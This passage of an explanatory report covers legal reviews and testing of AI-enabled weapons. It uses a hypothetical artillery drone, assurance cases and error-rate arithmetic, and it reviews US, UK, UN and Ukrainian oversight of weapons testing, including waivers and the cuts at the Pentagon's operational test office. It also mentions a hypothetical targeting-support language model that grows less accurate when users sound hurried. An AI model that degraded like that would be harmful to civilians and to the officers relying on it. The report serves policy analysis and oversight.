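Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a review whenever a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon or a new way of fighting. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that a review can be fairly light while a weapon is only being studied, but that reviewers usually look more closely once development begins. A final check before the weapon enters service may be quicker if earlier reviews found no problem.

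An early review of the drone is useful because a lawyer who reads the test plan can ask for more tracked ambulances before the trial, rather than only pointing out afterwards that there were too few.

A state that buys the drone abroad has to conduct its own review and can't rely on the manufacturer's opinion or another government's. The United Kingdom reviews even equipment that another state has already reviewed and put into service. The exporter's trials may also not match the buyer's planned use. If the exporter flew them over wheat fields and the buyer plans to use the drone over olive groves, the buyer needs the detailed results to see how far they apply.

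Many states seem to ignore the duty. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons, although the Protocol has about 175 parties. States tend to keep their reviews secret, so the true number may be higher.

### Whether decision-support software counts

The drone is clearly a weapon, and its recognition software is part of it. In a 2017 paper that Buchan quotes, the Netherlands and Switzerland likewise treated a missile's targeting sensor as part of the weapon, saying that reviewers have to consider the two together.

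Software that only recommends targets is harder to classify because it doesn't injure anyone itself. Suppose the army installs the drone's recogniser on a laptop and uses it to suggest targets to a howitzer crew. Buchan argues that a "means of warfare" includes equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability. On that reading, Israel's Lavender is a means of warfare even though people make the final decisions, and so is Gospel, which suggests buildings and other structures as targets, but software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate is not. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a stand-alone targeting tool could go without legal review there.

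Buchan's reading seems right, because a mistake by the recogniser can lead to an attack on the same van whether the software is in the drone or on the laptop. Goussac and Liivoja avoid the classification problem by relying on Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to respect the law of war and ensure respect for it. They argue that a state has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations if it fields a military AI tool without assessing whether anyone can use it lawfully. This duty extends beyond new weapons and still applies after fielding.

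A new way of using an approved weapon can also require a review. Buchan gives the example of attacking with swarms of AI-enabled drones, which is a method of warfare. If a reviewer approved the artillery drone for use on its own, an army that wants to launch 20 together needs a new review and tests with 20 drones in the air.

### The reviewer's questions

Article 36 prescribes no procedure, but the main questions follow from the law.

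| Question | Evidence the reviewer needs | Use of AI test results |
|---|---|---|
| Does a specific rule ban this kind of weapon? | Design documents and warhead tests | Very little |
| Would it cause unnecessary suffering? | Medical and blast data | Very little |
| Is it indiscriminate by nature? | Proof that an attacker can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects | Recognition, boundary and abort tests in the easiest intended conditions |
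| Would its normal or expected use be unlawful? | Results from the whole operating envelope, including trials with operators and an opposing team | Nearly all of them |

Specific bans mostly concern materials and effects. For example, one treaty prohibits weapons designed to injure people with fragments that X-rays can't detect, so the reviewer has to know what the drone's casing is made of. States also have to check other branches of international law. Human rights law can matter a great deal for a surveillance tool, though probably less for the artillery drone.

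The question about indiscriminate weapons sets a low standard. In its trial, the drone labelled none of the 6,200 civilian vehicles as targets and found most of the guns, which is enough to meet that standard. But a programme office can't treat this result as proof that the drone is lawful to use near a town.

Most of the test evidence bears on the question of normal or expected use. Reviewers don't have to consider every possible misuse. They can start with the operating envelope, which describes the use the army expects, but an exercise may show that commanders use the weapon differently. If six commanders in ten launch the drone over a suburb when a mission is urgent, reviewers should treat suburbs as part of its expected use, even though the envelope excludes them.

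Commanders usually apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions during an operation. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), the weapons review should also cover these rules when a system makes these assessments itself. The drone identifies which vehicles are guns, so the reviewer needs its error rates. Its commander judges proportionality before launch, so the reviewer also needs evidence that the commander receives an accurate estimate of harm in time.

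Buchan warns that when nobody can explain how a neural network distinguishes civilians from combatants, its good test record "may be more luck than judgement". A large test can easily rule out chance, because a drone that mislabelled 1 vehicle in 100 would almost certainly make a mistake among 6,200. The lack of an explanation matters more in untested conditions. If engineers could show that the software recognises guns by their barrels and ignores the ground, the reviewer would have some reason to expect it to work in snow.

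### The possible outcomes

A reviewer can approve the weapon, approve it with limits, send it back for more work or refuse it. In an earlier Lieber Institute article, Goussac and Liivoja write that if the reviewer finds that the weapon's normal use would be unlawful, that finding should override any advice in favour of using it. If the reviewer finds the use lawful, they write, officials can still reject the weapon on technical, military or ethical grounds.

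The drone's trial covered only farmland in daylight, so unconditional approval would be hard to justify. Approval with limits fits that evidence much better. Australia's guide to reviews allows for such an approval, with the wording "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations".

Whether a reviewer should send a weapon back or refuse it depends on whether further work could change the outcome of the review. If the only problem with a drone is that nobody has tested it at night, the reviewer can ask for night flights or exclude night use. If it attacks civilian vehicles almost as often as it attacks guns in every setting where the army intends to use it, and retraining hasn't helped, the reviewer should refuse it.

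Buchan puts the burden of proof on the technical experts, who have to satisfy the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may restrict the system to defensive use, stable surroundings or direct human control, and may have to reject it if those restrictions are inadequate. This seems right, because otherwise a programme could improve its chance of approval by testing less.

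### An assurance case for the drone

An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and the assumptions it rests on. It is useful in a legal review because a lawyer who can't judge a neural network can still see which conclusion depends on which test. A short one for the drone might look like this:

- **Claim:** In daylight over open farmland, with visibility of at least 2 kilometres and no more than 50 civilian vehicles in the box, the drone will strike an average of no more than 0.05 civilian vehicles per mission.
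- **Argument:** The expected number of strikes on civilian vehicles is no higher than the number of those vehicles multiplied by the rate at which the drone mislabels them. With 50 vehicles and a rate of 1 in 1,050, that comes to about 0.048.
- **Evidence:** The drone flew over 6,200 civilian vehicles without mislabelling any. Allowing for some correlation within each flight, testers can rule out a rate above about 1 in 1,050 with 95 per cent confidence. Separate trials show that the drone stays inside its box.
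- **Assumptions:** The vehicles in the box resemble those in the trial. Their number stays at or below 50 until the mission ends. The enemy has no new way to make the drone attack civilian vehicles, and the army fields the version that the testers flew.

The number of vehicles is the least well-supported figure, because it may come from a single reconnaissance flight shortly before launch, while the error rate comes from 124 flights. If another 200 vehicles use the road during the mission, the expected number of strikes rises to about 0.24, nearly five times the claimed maximum. Testers could film 50 similar areas and count the traffic again 40 minutes later. If more than 50 new vehicles appeared in ten of those areas, the army would have to shorten the mission or exclude main roads.

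The claim also has a gap, because it treats all civilian vehicles alike. The trial included only 60 ambulances, so testers can't rule out that the drone would attack 1 in 20 of them. One ambulance in the box could therefore add about 0.05 expected strikes, doubling the total. Either the claim has to exclude areas where the army expects ambulances, or testers have to fly the drone over many more ambulances.

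The army chose the limit of 0.05, so even with a complete case, the reviewer would still have to judge whether a weapon that meets that limit can comply with the law.

Assurance cases can also give false comfort. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case, a similar document, had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious fire hazards. The reviewer should therefore give the drone's case to an engineer outside the programme and ask them to find the faults in it.

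### Turning a poor result into a limit

Buchan describes an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes civilians from combatants accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. Rather than reject it, the reviewer can give commanders a checklist so that they use it only in conditions where it works. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), from the International Committee of the Red Cross, likewise provides for conditions on a weapon's use, which the army then writes into its rules of engagement or operating procedures.

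For the drone, part of this is arithmetic:

maximum civilian vehicles in the box = accepted strikes on civilian vehicles per mission / highest plausible error rate

Suppose testers take the drone to a new region, where it mislabels 12 of 6,000 civilian vehicles. That is 1 in 500, four times the rate the specification allows. If the errors are independent, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1 in 310. With an accepted maximum of 0.05, the drone could still search areas with up to 15 civilian vehicles. In practice, the army could use it only in places without regular traffic, such as open desert or empty hill country.

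Other results call for other kinds of limit.

| Test result | Limit on use |
|---|---|
| No mistakes, but only 299 civilian vehicles tested | Open desert with no more than five civilian vehicles |
| More false targets as visibility falls below 2 kilometres | No launch below 2 kilometres |
| 1 tracked drilling rig in 100 mislabelled | No quarries or drilling sites in the box |
| Too few ambulances in the trial | No use near hospitals, evacuation routes or recent strikes |
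| Attacks on guns close to people on foot | Operator's permission for any target near a building |

A limit helps only if a commander can tell whether it applies. A commander can check "No more than 15 civilian vehicles counted in the past 30 minutes", and an investigator can examine it later, whereas "Do not use where civilian vehicles are common" is too easy to interpret optimistically. If the drone's errors depend on something commanders can't see, such as the angle at which a camera views a tarpaulin, the reviewer has to exclude a much wider range of conditions or send the drone back.

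The limit a review sets on targeting software is often a procedure. Israel's Where's Daddy? system tracks people to their homes, so its normal use creates a clear risk to families and neighbours. Buchan thinks a review should require commanders to estimate civilian harm carefully before each attack, and to consider waiting or using a less destructive weapon. Testers can measure whether operators have time for those steps at the planned tempo.

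Limits can also make an approval misleading. If a reviewer approves the drone only for empty desert, but the army is likely to fight only in farmland full of villages, the approval does not cover the expected use. The reviewer should compare the limits with the army's plans before signing.

### When a result expires

Test results describe how one version of a system behaved in one set of conditions. If the system or the conditions change, the results no longer support a legal approval based on them.

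| Change | Evidence in doubt | What testers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | All the recognition results | Repeat the recognition trial with unseen cases |
| Other software update | Results for the changed function and any that depend on it | Replay stored cases, then repeat the affected flights |
| New theatre | Error rates for local vehicles, ground and weather | Fly over local traffic or a close match |
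| New enemy countermeasures | Detection and false-positive rates | Give the opposing team the new decoys and nets |
| Learning in the field | Results for every function that the learning can alter | Freeze the software and test that version |

States and scholars disagree about how large a change to a weapon must be before it needs a new legal review. The UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) sets one of the strictest rules, requiring a further review after any change in a system's use or capability. Australia has decided to review autonomous weapons throughout their life, including their time in service. Buchan considers continuous review unnecessary and would require a new review only after a material change. The Lieber Institute's article on war algorithms suggests borrowing a similar standard from experts on cyber operations, who distinguish significant changes from minor ones that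 don't affect how a weapon operates.

American policy, in Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve a variant of an autonomous weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved before. The clause appears in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a paper for the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague.

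Words such as "material" and "substantially" are hard to apply to a change in an AI system before anyone has tested it. Buchan's example of an immaterial change is making an AI-enabled drone smaller and lighter to save fuel, but a lighter aircraft may shake more in the wind and blur the images its software has to interpret. A sensible compromise is to test after every change and notify the legal reviewer if the system's behaviour changes. Testers could run the old and new versions on stored images of the same 6,000 vehicles, and notify the reviewer if the new version labels any vehicle as a target that the old one did not. They would still need test flights to find faults that the stored images don't reveal.

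A change in the law can also make a review out of date. Buchan argues that a state has to review its weapons again when it takes on new obligations, such as those in a treaty on autonomous weapons.

### Repeated review after fielding

Most of these rules apply only when the system or its surroundings change, which Kwik identifies as a gap. In one of his hypothetical cases, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because a pattern in local clothing, seen from a certain angle, confuses the software. In another, a language model that helps officers analyse targets becomes faster and less accurate when their wording suggests they are in a hurry. Both faults were present from the start, but careful testing missed them. Only people's knowledge of the systems has changed, so most of the rules would not require a new review.

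Belgium's rule already seems to cover this situation. As Kwik quotes it, the rule requires a new assessment when relevant information becomes available after the first one. Other states could copy that wording without much difficulty.

Kwik proposes that reviewers treat every approval as provisional, collect data from operations without waiting for complaints, and revise their limits immediately when they learn something new. After the clothing incidents, for example, a reviewer might bar the drones from regions where people wear such patterns. Kwik presents this as good practice, not an existing legal duty, and accepts that it would heavily burden states with few resources.

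A new review would probably take longer than the month in which the civilians died, so under the proposal, commanders would also monitor harm to civilians, share reports with other units and pass them up to the reviewers. Sharing matters because one unit may see too few mistakes to recognise a fault. Suppose ten platoons each launch 20 attacks, and 1 attack in 40 kills civilians by mistake. Each platoon has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes, but the ten together have an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least three.

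Commanders would then have to act on incomplete information. In Kwik's clothing example, they could reasonably stop using the drones, use them only where reconnaissance finds no local civilians, or keep them for defence in places without civilians. Launching the drones after checking only for patterned clothes would be unreasonable, because the reports show that local civilians are dying but don't prove that their clothes are the cause.

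The proposal depends on armies looking for civilian harm after attacks, which they often do badly. Kwik cites research by Hathaway and Khan which found that American assessments after attacks had too few resources and incomplete data. Such assessments usually focus on whether the attack achieved its military aim. Software could help by recording every input and output, as long as the record survives the attack.

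Human Rights Watch welcomes responsible improvement but objects to improving a system on the battlefield instead of finding out beforehand how it behaves. It argues that withdrawing a system that an army fielded too early is not a sufficient safeguard, because the attacks have already happened. Kwik's proposal assumes that the army has met all its existing duties to test and review, so the two positions are compatible in principle. In practice, an official under pressure might accept weaker evidence because an approval is only provisional, so the reviewer should demand as much evidence as for a permanent one.

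### Whether reviews are a sufficient safeguard

*Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020) calls reviews a critical mechanism when states do them properly. Reviewers can stop an inherently unlawful weapon, or restrict one that can't comply predictably and reliably in some circumstances. Buchan adds that a good review also tells commanders how to use a complex system lawfully. The drone's limits on traffic and visibility support this view because they turn test results into instructions a commander can follow. Sanders and Copeland acknowledge that few states conduct reviews and that no standard method exists.

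In a July 2026 contribution to a symposium on the international law blog Opinio Juris, Goussac and Liivoja consider weapons reviews essential but insufficient. Reviews are essential because the law requires them, and because no international inspectors check military AI as they check nuclear and chemical weapons. A state that explains how it conducts reviews can give others some confidence without revealing the results. Reviews are insufficient partly because AI has many functions, keeps changing after approval and is hard to test, and because companies hold much of the information reviewers need. Better tests and contracts could reduce these problems. But tests cannot show which uses of AI states should prohibit altogether, and a national reviewer can only apply existing law.

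Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross argue that some systems are too unpredictable for anyone to use lawfully. Since 2021 the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Human Rights Watch makes a similar argument about targeting software and adds that reviewers lack adequate information when armies adopt systems faster than testers can examine them.

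A reviewer who can't foresee a weapon's effects in its expected use can refuse to approve it, so this position doesn't mean, as people sometimes say, that such systems can't be reviewed. An honest review would then have the same result as a ban. The disagreement is about whether to trust national officials, working mostly in secret, to refuse a weapon that their own armed forces want. The small number of states known to conduct reviews is a strong argument for an international rule. Such a rule would still depend on testing, because somebody has to show whether a particular system is predictable enough.

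The ICRC's *working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) also recommends limits that don't depend on test results, banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting others to objects that are military by nature. The artillery drone would probably satisfy both rules, since it looks for guns. A version that attacked barns where soldiers might have hidden guns would break the second rule, however well it performed in trials, because a barn becomes a military objective only through its use.

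### Testing in the UN talks of 2026

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, shows how far states had provisionally agreed on testing by 18 December 2025. It would prohibit the use of these weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. States should make sure they understand the weapons' capabilities and limitations through testing, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". They should also conduct legal reviews, and review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets.

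The draft sets no standard for the tests. It doesn't mention independent test data, error rates or trials with an opposing force, and an army could perhaps satisfy it with simulation alone. Most of the provisions on testing and review use "should", though parties to Additional Protocol I would keep their existing duties. In a March 2026 statement on the draft, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, cautioned against tests based on "realistic simulations". It also asked the experts to delete the word "significant", which it thought would make the rule on modifications too permissive.

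The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after further changes. At a preparatory meeting later that month, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its chairman said that the measures to reduce risk depend on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. Austria complained at the same meeting that important paragraphs had disappeared and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down". The December wording therefore shows what was under negotiation, but not necessarily what states accepted.

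On 21 November, parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the opponents, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons, while most participating governments said it was not designed for automated targeting. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will then decide whether to make it binding.

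## Who runs the tests and who can waive them

Suppose the artillery drone responds too slowly to 1 abort command in 100. It has a 5 per cent chance of getting through a trial of 299 commands without a slow response. If its developer runs the trial five times and reports only the best result, the chance of a clean report rises to about 23 per cent. The report would look the same either way, so a legal reviewer also needs to know who ran the trial and whether they had a reason to want a pass.

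The United States is the best-documented case because it publishes many of its rules and Congress's auditors examine how well the armed forces follow them.

### The testers and their employers

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes the main testers in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). The table's last column adds the pressure each is likely to feel.

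| Tester | Role | Likely pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests the system during design | Wants to sell it |
| Programme office, which manages the purchase | May run its own developmental tests or review the developer's data | Answers for cost and schedule |
| Test organisation of the Army, Navy or Air Force | Plans and conducts developmental and operational tests | Belongs to the service that wants the weapon |
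| The Pentagon's operational test office | Oversees operational tests and approves the plans for major programmes | Buys no weapons, but the defense secretary can cut its staff |

For autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 also requires the operational test office to oversee the standards for realistic tests and evaluate whether the weapons on its oversight list have met them. The Department of Defense requires testing whether or not a weapon is on that list. But if a weapon is not on the list, the service that wants it can also decide whether the testing was sufficient.

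### Who approves an autonomous weapon

Under the directive, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. None of them works for the service buying the weapon, which gives the review some independence, but they don't run the tests and so depend on the evidence others give them.

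The directive exempts four kinds of system from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people;
- similar supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

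The artillery drone needs both approvals because it searches for targets. Its maker can't avoid them by arguing that the operator has already selected "all self-propelled guns in the box", since under the directive a general class of target doesn't count as a selected group. The version that needs an operator's permission before every attack would be exempt, provided nobody could switch it to attack without permission. The exemption seems reasonable if operators examine each request, but it doesn't require evidence that they do.

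The exemption for defensive weapons is also less safe than it sounds. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 would probably qualify for it. Exempt weapons still have to go through testing, legal review and the ordinary approval process for buying weapons, and commanders need the senior officials' approval to use them outside the exempt roles.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Any of the officials who would conduct the review can ask for the waiver. The waiver removes the requirement for senior officials to verify, before fielding, that the service has tested the weapon and reviewed its legality. The service must still do both, because those duties appear elsewhere in the directive.

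Calling a weapon a prototype doesn't exempt it from the review. The directive counts any operational use as fielding, however the department acquired the weapon, and excludes only tests, exercises and experiments.

### The cuts at the operational test office

Congress created the operational test office in 1983, and its duties include reporting to lawmakers each year on weapons programmes. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. The order reduced the office's civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. Hegseth estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year and help the department field weapons faster.

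The office had 173 programmes on its oversight list at the time and later removed 90. Employees told GAO that some programmes had been cancelled or merged, while for others the office had decided that oversight was no longer necessary. If it added none, the number of programmes per civilian employee rose from about 1.6 to 2.8, even though the list had shrunk by half. (These figures include administrative staff and leave out military staff.)

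GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. The staff who assess individual weapons said they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

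Much of this evidence comes from employees, who have an interest in defending their office. GAO reported a greater risk of hidden faults but did not identify a faulty weapon that the office would previously have caught. Still, the loss of expertise is a serious problem for AI weapons. Breaking Defense reports that one gap was in electronic warfare, and an assessor who doesn't understand jamming could easily accept a drone trial with unrealistically weak jamming.

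The staff also worried that the services might use the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route for developing and fielding weapons, to avoid some operational tests. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee such programmes.

### The 2026 strategy and memorandum

In January 2026 the department published an AI strategy that created a Barrier Removal Board. Kane and Chaudhry write that the board can waive "non-statutory" requirements for testing, contracting and hiring, which come from the department's own policies and not from an act of Congress. The board therefore can't cancel the operational test office's legal duty to approve test plans for major programmes or waive the law of war. But many of the detailed rules on testing AI, including those on independent test sets, are in a department manual, so the board may be able to waive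 them.

The strategy also requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. In May the department increased the number of companies authorised to supply such models for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each company released a new model every three months, the department would have to adopt 32 a year and would usually be evaluating two or three at once. Kane and Chaudhry say it has not expanded its evaluation staff and facilities to match. They support removing old barriers but warn that operators learn not to trust a model whose faults nobody has identified.

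Thirty days could be enough to repeat a prepared experiment with operators if the scenes, staff and classified computers are ready, but it's probably too short to design one from scratch. Test time matters less if a model only drafts routine emails, so a single deadline for every use makes little sense.

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, which ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, also called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". One of its four pillars was assurance, which means ensuring that AI is reliable, controllable and lawful. But according to Kane and Chaudhry, it did not name an office to do this work or direct money to it.

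### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

In October 2026 GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examined how the department applies its policy on responsible AI. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each, including automatic target recognition. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) report these results:

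- Six officials said their offices had identified risks in operational use, and four said theirs had not.
- Four said none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI.
- Seven expected continuous monitoring after deployment, while three didn't know whether there would be any.

The six offices that found risks may be the more careful ones, since an office can report no risks simply because it hasn't looked. The result on requirements is more worrying, because if nobody has turned a principle into a requirement, even an independent tester has no agreed standard for failing the system.

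GAO ran the survey between June and August 2025, before the January strategy, so the strategy can't have caused these results. Some projects were also at an early stage. GAO warned that ten cases can't show how common the problems are across the department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026.

The division that promotes responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staff shortage but, according to NPR, had not acted on them by 22 October.

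### The case for speed

Hegseth argues in his strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This can be true of a particular weapon. Suppose an army's existing artillery kills four civilians a month, and a new drone would kill one if it works as intended. There is a one-in-five chance that the drone has a hidden fault and would kill 20. A six-month test would certainly find any such fault, but the artillery would kill 24 civilians during those six months.

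If the army fields the drone immediately and would notice the fault within a month, it can return to artillery, and expected deaths over the six months fall to about 13. If it wouldn't notice the fault in that time, expected deaths rise to about 29. Fielding the drone immediately saves lives on average only if the army would discover the fault within about four and a half months. Armies often can't find out what their weapons hit, so many will overestimate how quickly they would notice. The calculation leaves out the soldiers who might die waiting for the drone, and counting them would strengthen the case for speed.

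Critics are right that the traditional system is slow. GAO found in 2025 that 79 major programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver their first capabilities. Programmes often blame delays on problems found in testing, but those faults existed before the tests found them, and GAO argues that the tests mostly reveal plans that were too optimistic from the start.

A single large test near the end of development also works poorly for software, because the developer may replace the tested version within weeks. GAO recommends involving testers and users early and testing repeatedly, as successful companies do. Monthly trials over a year can cover snow, harvest and new enemy decoys, and engineers can fix each fault before they build more software on top of it.

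Frequent trials find more faults, but they don't necessarily prove more about the final version, because results count only for the version tested. If the drone flies over 500 civilian vehicles a month without a mistake, and the developer changes the recogniser every month, the last version has only 500 clean results, which support an upper limit of about 1 in 170 on its error rate. The army still needs a larger trial of that version before it approves a weapon for use near civilians.

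Early involvement can also weaken testers' independence. A tester who has spent three years helping engineers improve the drone may be reluctant to fail it. The people who advise the developer should therefore not keep the secret test cases or decide whether the drone passes.

Frequent trials need more testers, so none of this justifies having fewer. The strongest reform would cut duplicate paperwork and waiting time but keep the staff, the secret test cases and someone outside the programme with the power to object.

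### What Congress has done

Congress has mostly required the department to report what it does. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) traces these duties through the annual defence acts. The 2024 act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. Until the end of 2029, the 2025 act requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

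Section 1061 of the 2026 act adds a duty to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver of the directive. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. It must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long officials expect the waiver to last.

This makes a secret waiver harder, but the committees receive the notice after the decision, when a weapon could already be in use. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the department doesn't have to send an update if a waiver lasts longer than expected. The duty to notify covers waivers of the directive, so it doesn't seem to apply if the Barrier Removal Board waives a rule in a testing manual.

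Another section of the 2026 act requires a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, and assessments of major AI systems by January 2028. Those deadlines are too slow for a target of adopting new models within 30 days. The act also defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, so a targeting tool with 200 users might escape assessment even if it influenced many attacks.

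The bills for 2027 went further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee version that would write the senior review into law and set criteria for testing. Weapons would need fail-safe mechanisms, records of how they selected targets and a way for operators to intervene. The operational test office would have to ensure that the weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries, although the administration had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could help testers learn from other programmes.

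The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon but covered more kinds of software. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would extend the department's policy to AI that helps plan operations, develop targets or recommend attacks. This would address a gap in the existing directive, which excludes systems that are not weapons.

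On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text of the FY2027 NDAA negotiated between the two chambers, but the bill was not yet law. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reported that day that the House and Senate seemed to have different plans for passing it, because the Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded.

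The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on deputy directors for the operational test office, a repository for test data and an alternative route for testing some programmes. The first two concern problems GAO had raised: the 2025 reorganisation eliminated senior deputy posts, and the office relied on a contractor's data repository. Negotiators often change or drop committee proposals, so only the enacted text can show whether the Senate committee's testing criteria became law.

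### Britain and Ukraine

Britain gives some of these roles to separate bodies. After the inquiry into the Nimrod crash, it created the Military Aviation Authority to regulate the safety of military flying independently of the people who buy and operate the aircraft. Such a regulator is well placed to assess whether the drone could leave its permitted area and crash, but air safety doesn't cover the choice of targets. Military lawyers at a defence doctrine centre, outside the procurement organisation, conduct Britain's legal reviews of weapons, but they depend on others for test data.

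In Ukraine's scheme for foreign weapons, the front-line soldiers who use the weapons also test them. They have good reason to report a drone that doesn't work, because their lives may depend on it. But they often can't find out what a drone hit, so their independence from the manufacturer doesn't make them good judges of compliance with the law.

### Questions an outsider can ask

A journalist, legislator or foreign buyer may never see the test data, but can still ask how the test was organised.

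- **Who employs the testers, and who decides on their promotion or next contract?** If the answer is the programme office, someone outside it should have checked the results.
- **Who chose the scenarios?** The developer should not have seen the final test cases or had the power to remove them.
- **Did the testers collect the raw data themselves?** A government report based on the developer's summary is still mostly the developer's evidence.
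- **How many trials took place?** The number should match the number in the report, with an explanation for every trial left out.
- **Did anyone waive, shorten or postpone a test?** There should be a name, a reason and an expiry date for each decision, including decisions to waive a department's internal rules.
- **Did the testers have the right expertise and enough time?** One assessor with six programmes and no knowledge of jamming can be completely independent and still miss a serious fault.
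- **Can the testers report a failure to the legislature without the programme's permission?** If they can't, an official who wants the weapon may be able to suppress the result.
- **What happened the last time a system failed?** A test office that has never delayed or restricted a weapon may have been lucky, but it may also lack the power to do so.
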